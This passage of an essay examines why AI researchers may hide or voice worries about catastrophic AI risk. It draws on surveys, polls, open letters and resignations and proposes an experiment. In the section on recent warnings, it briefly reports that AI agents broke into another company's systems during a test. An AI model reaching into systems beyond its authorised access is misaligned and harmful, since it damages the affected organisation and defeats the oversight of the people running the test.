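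Hubinger and Wolfe spoke while still employed, so fear of dismissal did not silence them, though it may silence others. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, wrote when he left Google in 2023 that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His concern was for his employer's interests and had little to do with looking incompetent. Contracts can also keep people silent. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from criticising the company, and that staff who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. After the report, OpenAI said it would drop these terms.

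Researchers may also fear seeming biased. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Employees like her could be suspected of bias whether they play down the danger or warn of it. A company gains if the public thinks its product is safe, but critics also accuse companies of talking about danger to advertise how powerful their products are. By the logic of Morris's model, suspicion of both messages may discourage warnings less than suspicion of warnings alone.

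The interviews can't show how common any of these fears are. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, and those who agreed to take part were mostly people with something to say. Members of safety teams are over-represented, and researchers who keep quiet to protect their reputations are unlikely to explain this on camera.

### What they say anonymously

Surveys reach more of the researchers who haven't spoken publicly. Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.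 The median answer was 10%, and the average was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, and 26% answered at least 25%.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median a year earlier was 5% and the average 16.2%. AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the newer figures, so a researcher who put the risk at 10% in 2025 might have thought she was twice as worried as her typical colleague.

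These numbers show that worry was common among researchers well before the public warnings of September 2026. Grace cited a median of 5% in 2021. But the numbers don't show that anyone was lying. A researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe can honestly tell an audience that AI will probably turn out fine, just as the dam engineer can honestly say that the dam will probably hold.

The low response rate limits what one can conclude. If everyone who didn't answer the question put the risk below 10%, the share who put it higher would fall from 51% of those who answered to about 4% of those invited. That is very unlikely, and in the 2023 round most groups of researchers replied at similar rates, but worried people may still have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts also thinks that staff of the leading companies, the people Coxon was describing, are under-represented because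 their employers now publish less.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that the survey's wording inflates the answers about extinction. Wording certainly affects answers elsewhere in the survey. In the first round, researchers expected an even chance within 44 years that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others, asked when machines could do every occupation, said 121 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were giving socially desirable answers. A reader of his essay suggested instead that the second group had first estimated dates for several increasingly difficult jobs, and then gave a later date for all occupations to be consistent. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey, when worry about AI was much more respectable, which favours the reader's explanation.

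Two other surveys support the same conclusion but measure different things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks in late 2025, and they gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a loss of 100 billion dollars counted as a catastrophe, so this result isn't comparable with the figures for extinction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts gave their ratings anonymously to reduce the pressure to conform, then saw one another's reasoning and could revise their ratings. Anonymity protects their reputations, but they could still influence one another.

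In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed a small sample of 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. An expert can hold both views and may mention only one in public.

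Anonymous surveys can reveal beliefs that researchers hide, but they are also a poor test of Yudkowsky's argument. He thinks people mistake embarrassment for uncertainty about AI. Such people would give calm answers in private too, because their colleagues' calm has kept them from becoming alarmed.

### Who expects a warning now

According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, people who predicted catastrophe had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years. This changed over the summer, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test.

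In July, more than 1,250 researchers and executives signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes the letter's central claim, that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Later that month Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, published a paper about the pace of AI with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others.

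The July letter is about as safe a warning as an expert worried about her reputation could sign. It gives no probability or date, so events can't easily prove it wrong, and each signer would share any blame with more than a thousand others. If half of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited put the risk at 10% or more, that would be about 10,000 people, eight times as many as signed. But this gap doesn't measure fear for one's reputation, because the two groups differ, and a researcher worried about AI may not have seen the letter or may have disliked its proposal.

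The public is now receptive to warnings about AI. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports a mid-September poll for Politico of more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and in every country more people favoured pausing development than continuing it. Dima (2026), in *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză*, adds that the public considers researchers' warnings genuine. Coxon's resignation did not create this mood. A poll published the day after he left found that 68% of likely American voters favoured a pause on advanced AI, and the pollsters must have done most or all of their interviews before he resigned.

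Saying that AI could cause a catastrophe is safer for one's reputation than saying that it will. In the Politico poll, an average of 12% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and most researchers put the chance far below one half. Only selected audiences come close to expecting a catastrophe. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the average estimate beforehand was 50.5%.

Hubinger said more than 10%, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade at least 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. Ten percent is also the median answer in the AI Impacts survey, although the question set no deadline and counted a permanent loss of power as well as extinction. An expert might choose 10% to sound worried but reasonable, or because they believe it. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, took a bigger risk when he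 compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss.

Some scholars still express scepticism openly. In October the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argued that there is not yet evidence from self-modifying AI systems that general intelligence can keep accelerating on its own. As a mathematician, he presumably has less to lose than a young AI researcher if the AI field disagrees with him. In the model, a young researcher in a field that expects warnings would withhold reassuring evidence, but these surveys do not measure how often that happens.

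### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Many researchers may have kept quiet because they weren't very worried. Experts have underestimated how quickly AI would progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. These forecasts were about ability, not danger, but people who expected such slow progress had less reason to be alarmed.

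Bengio, for example, had been a tenured professor for many years before he began to warn the public about extinction, so he was not waiting for job security. He has said that researchers used to think AI was decades or centuries away and now think it may be only years away. He describes a change of mind, and the doubling of the median in AI Impacts' anonymous surveys suggests that many other researchers changed their minds too.

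Others may worry about feeding hype, since saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is extremely powerful. AI research has already gone through "winters", when it lost funding after exaggerated promises. Scientific American cites critics who think talk of distant catastrophes distracts people from discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers. A researcher who shares that view might put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and still think it wrong to talk about it.

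These explanations make different predictions, at least roughly.

| Reason for silence | If she answers anonymously | If she leaves an AI company | If respected colleagues speak out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of looking incompetent | More worried than in public | Little change | Speaks |
| Fear for a job, or of breaking a contract | More worried than in public | Speaks, unless a contract still binds her | Little change |
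| Fear of seeming biased | More worried than in public | Speaks, if her pay caused the suspicion | Little change |
| Worry about feeding hype | More worried than in public | Little change | Little change |
| Sincere disbelief | The same as in public | No change | No change, unless they persuade her |
| Mistaking others' calm for evidence | The same as in public | Little change | Becomes worried |

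Within days of Coxon's resignation, colleagues at the same companies spoke out, although AI had hardly changed in that time. This fits the first row, as well as Grace's idea that each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. But Coxon's posts drew millions of readers, so journalists were looking for such statements and may have reported views that people had stated before. The summer's incidents had also given researchers new evidence to worry about.

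Departures are hard to interpret because the most worried people may be the most likely to leave. Turner said it had been "literally my day job" to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone, so his view is unlikely to have surprised his employer. A fair test would compare what the same person said in public before and after leaving. Comparing statements before and after tenure would be better, because a university decides when to grant it and a researcher's worries seldom affect the date.

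None of the surveys described here compares signed answers with anonymous ones. The most informative test would be an experiment in which AI Impacts, in its next round, told a randomly chosen half of its respondents that it would publish their names. With about 1,500 answers, a gap of more than five percentage points in the share who put the risk at 10% or higher would be hard to explain by chance. AI Impacts would have to count the people who dropped out when they learned that their names would appear, since they might be the ones with the most to hide. It could also ask everyone to guess the median answer, to see whether researchers underestimate how worried their colleagues are.
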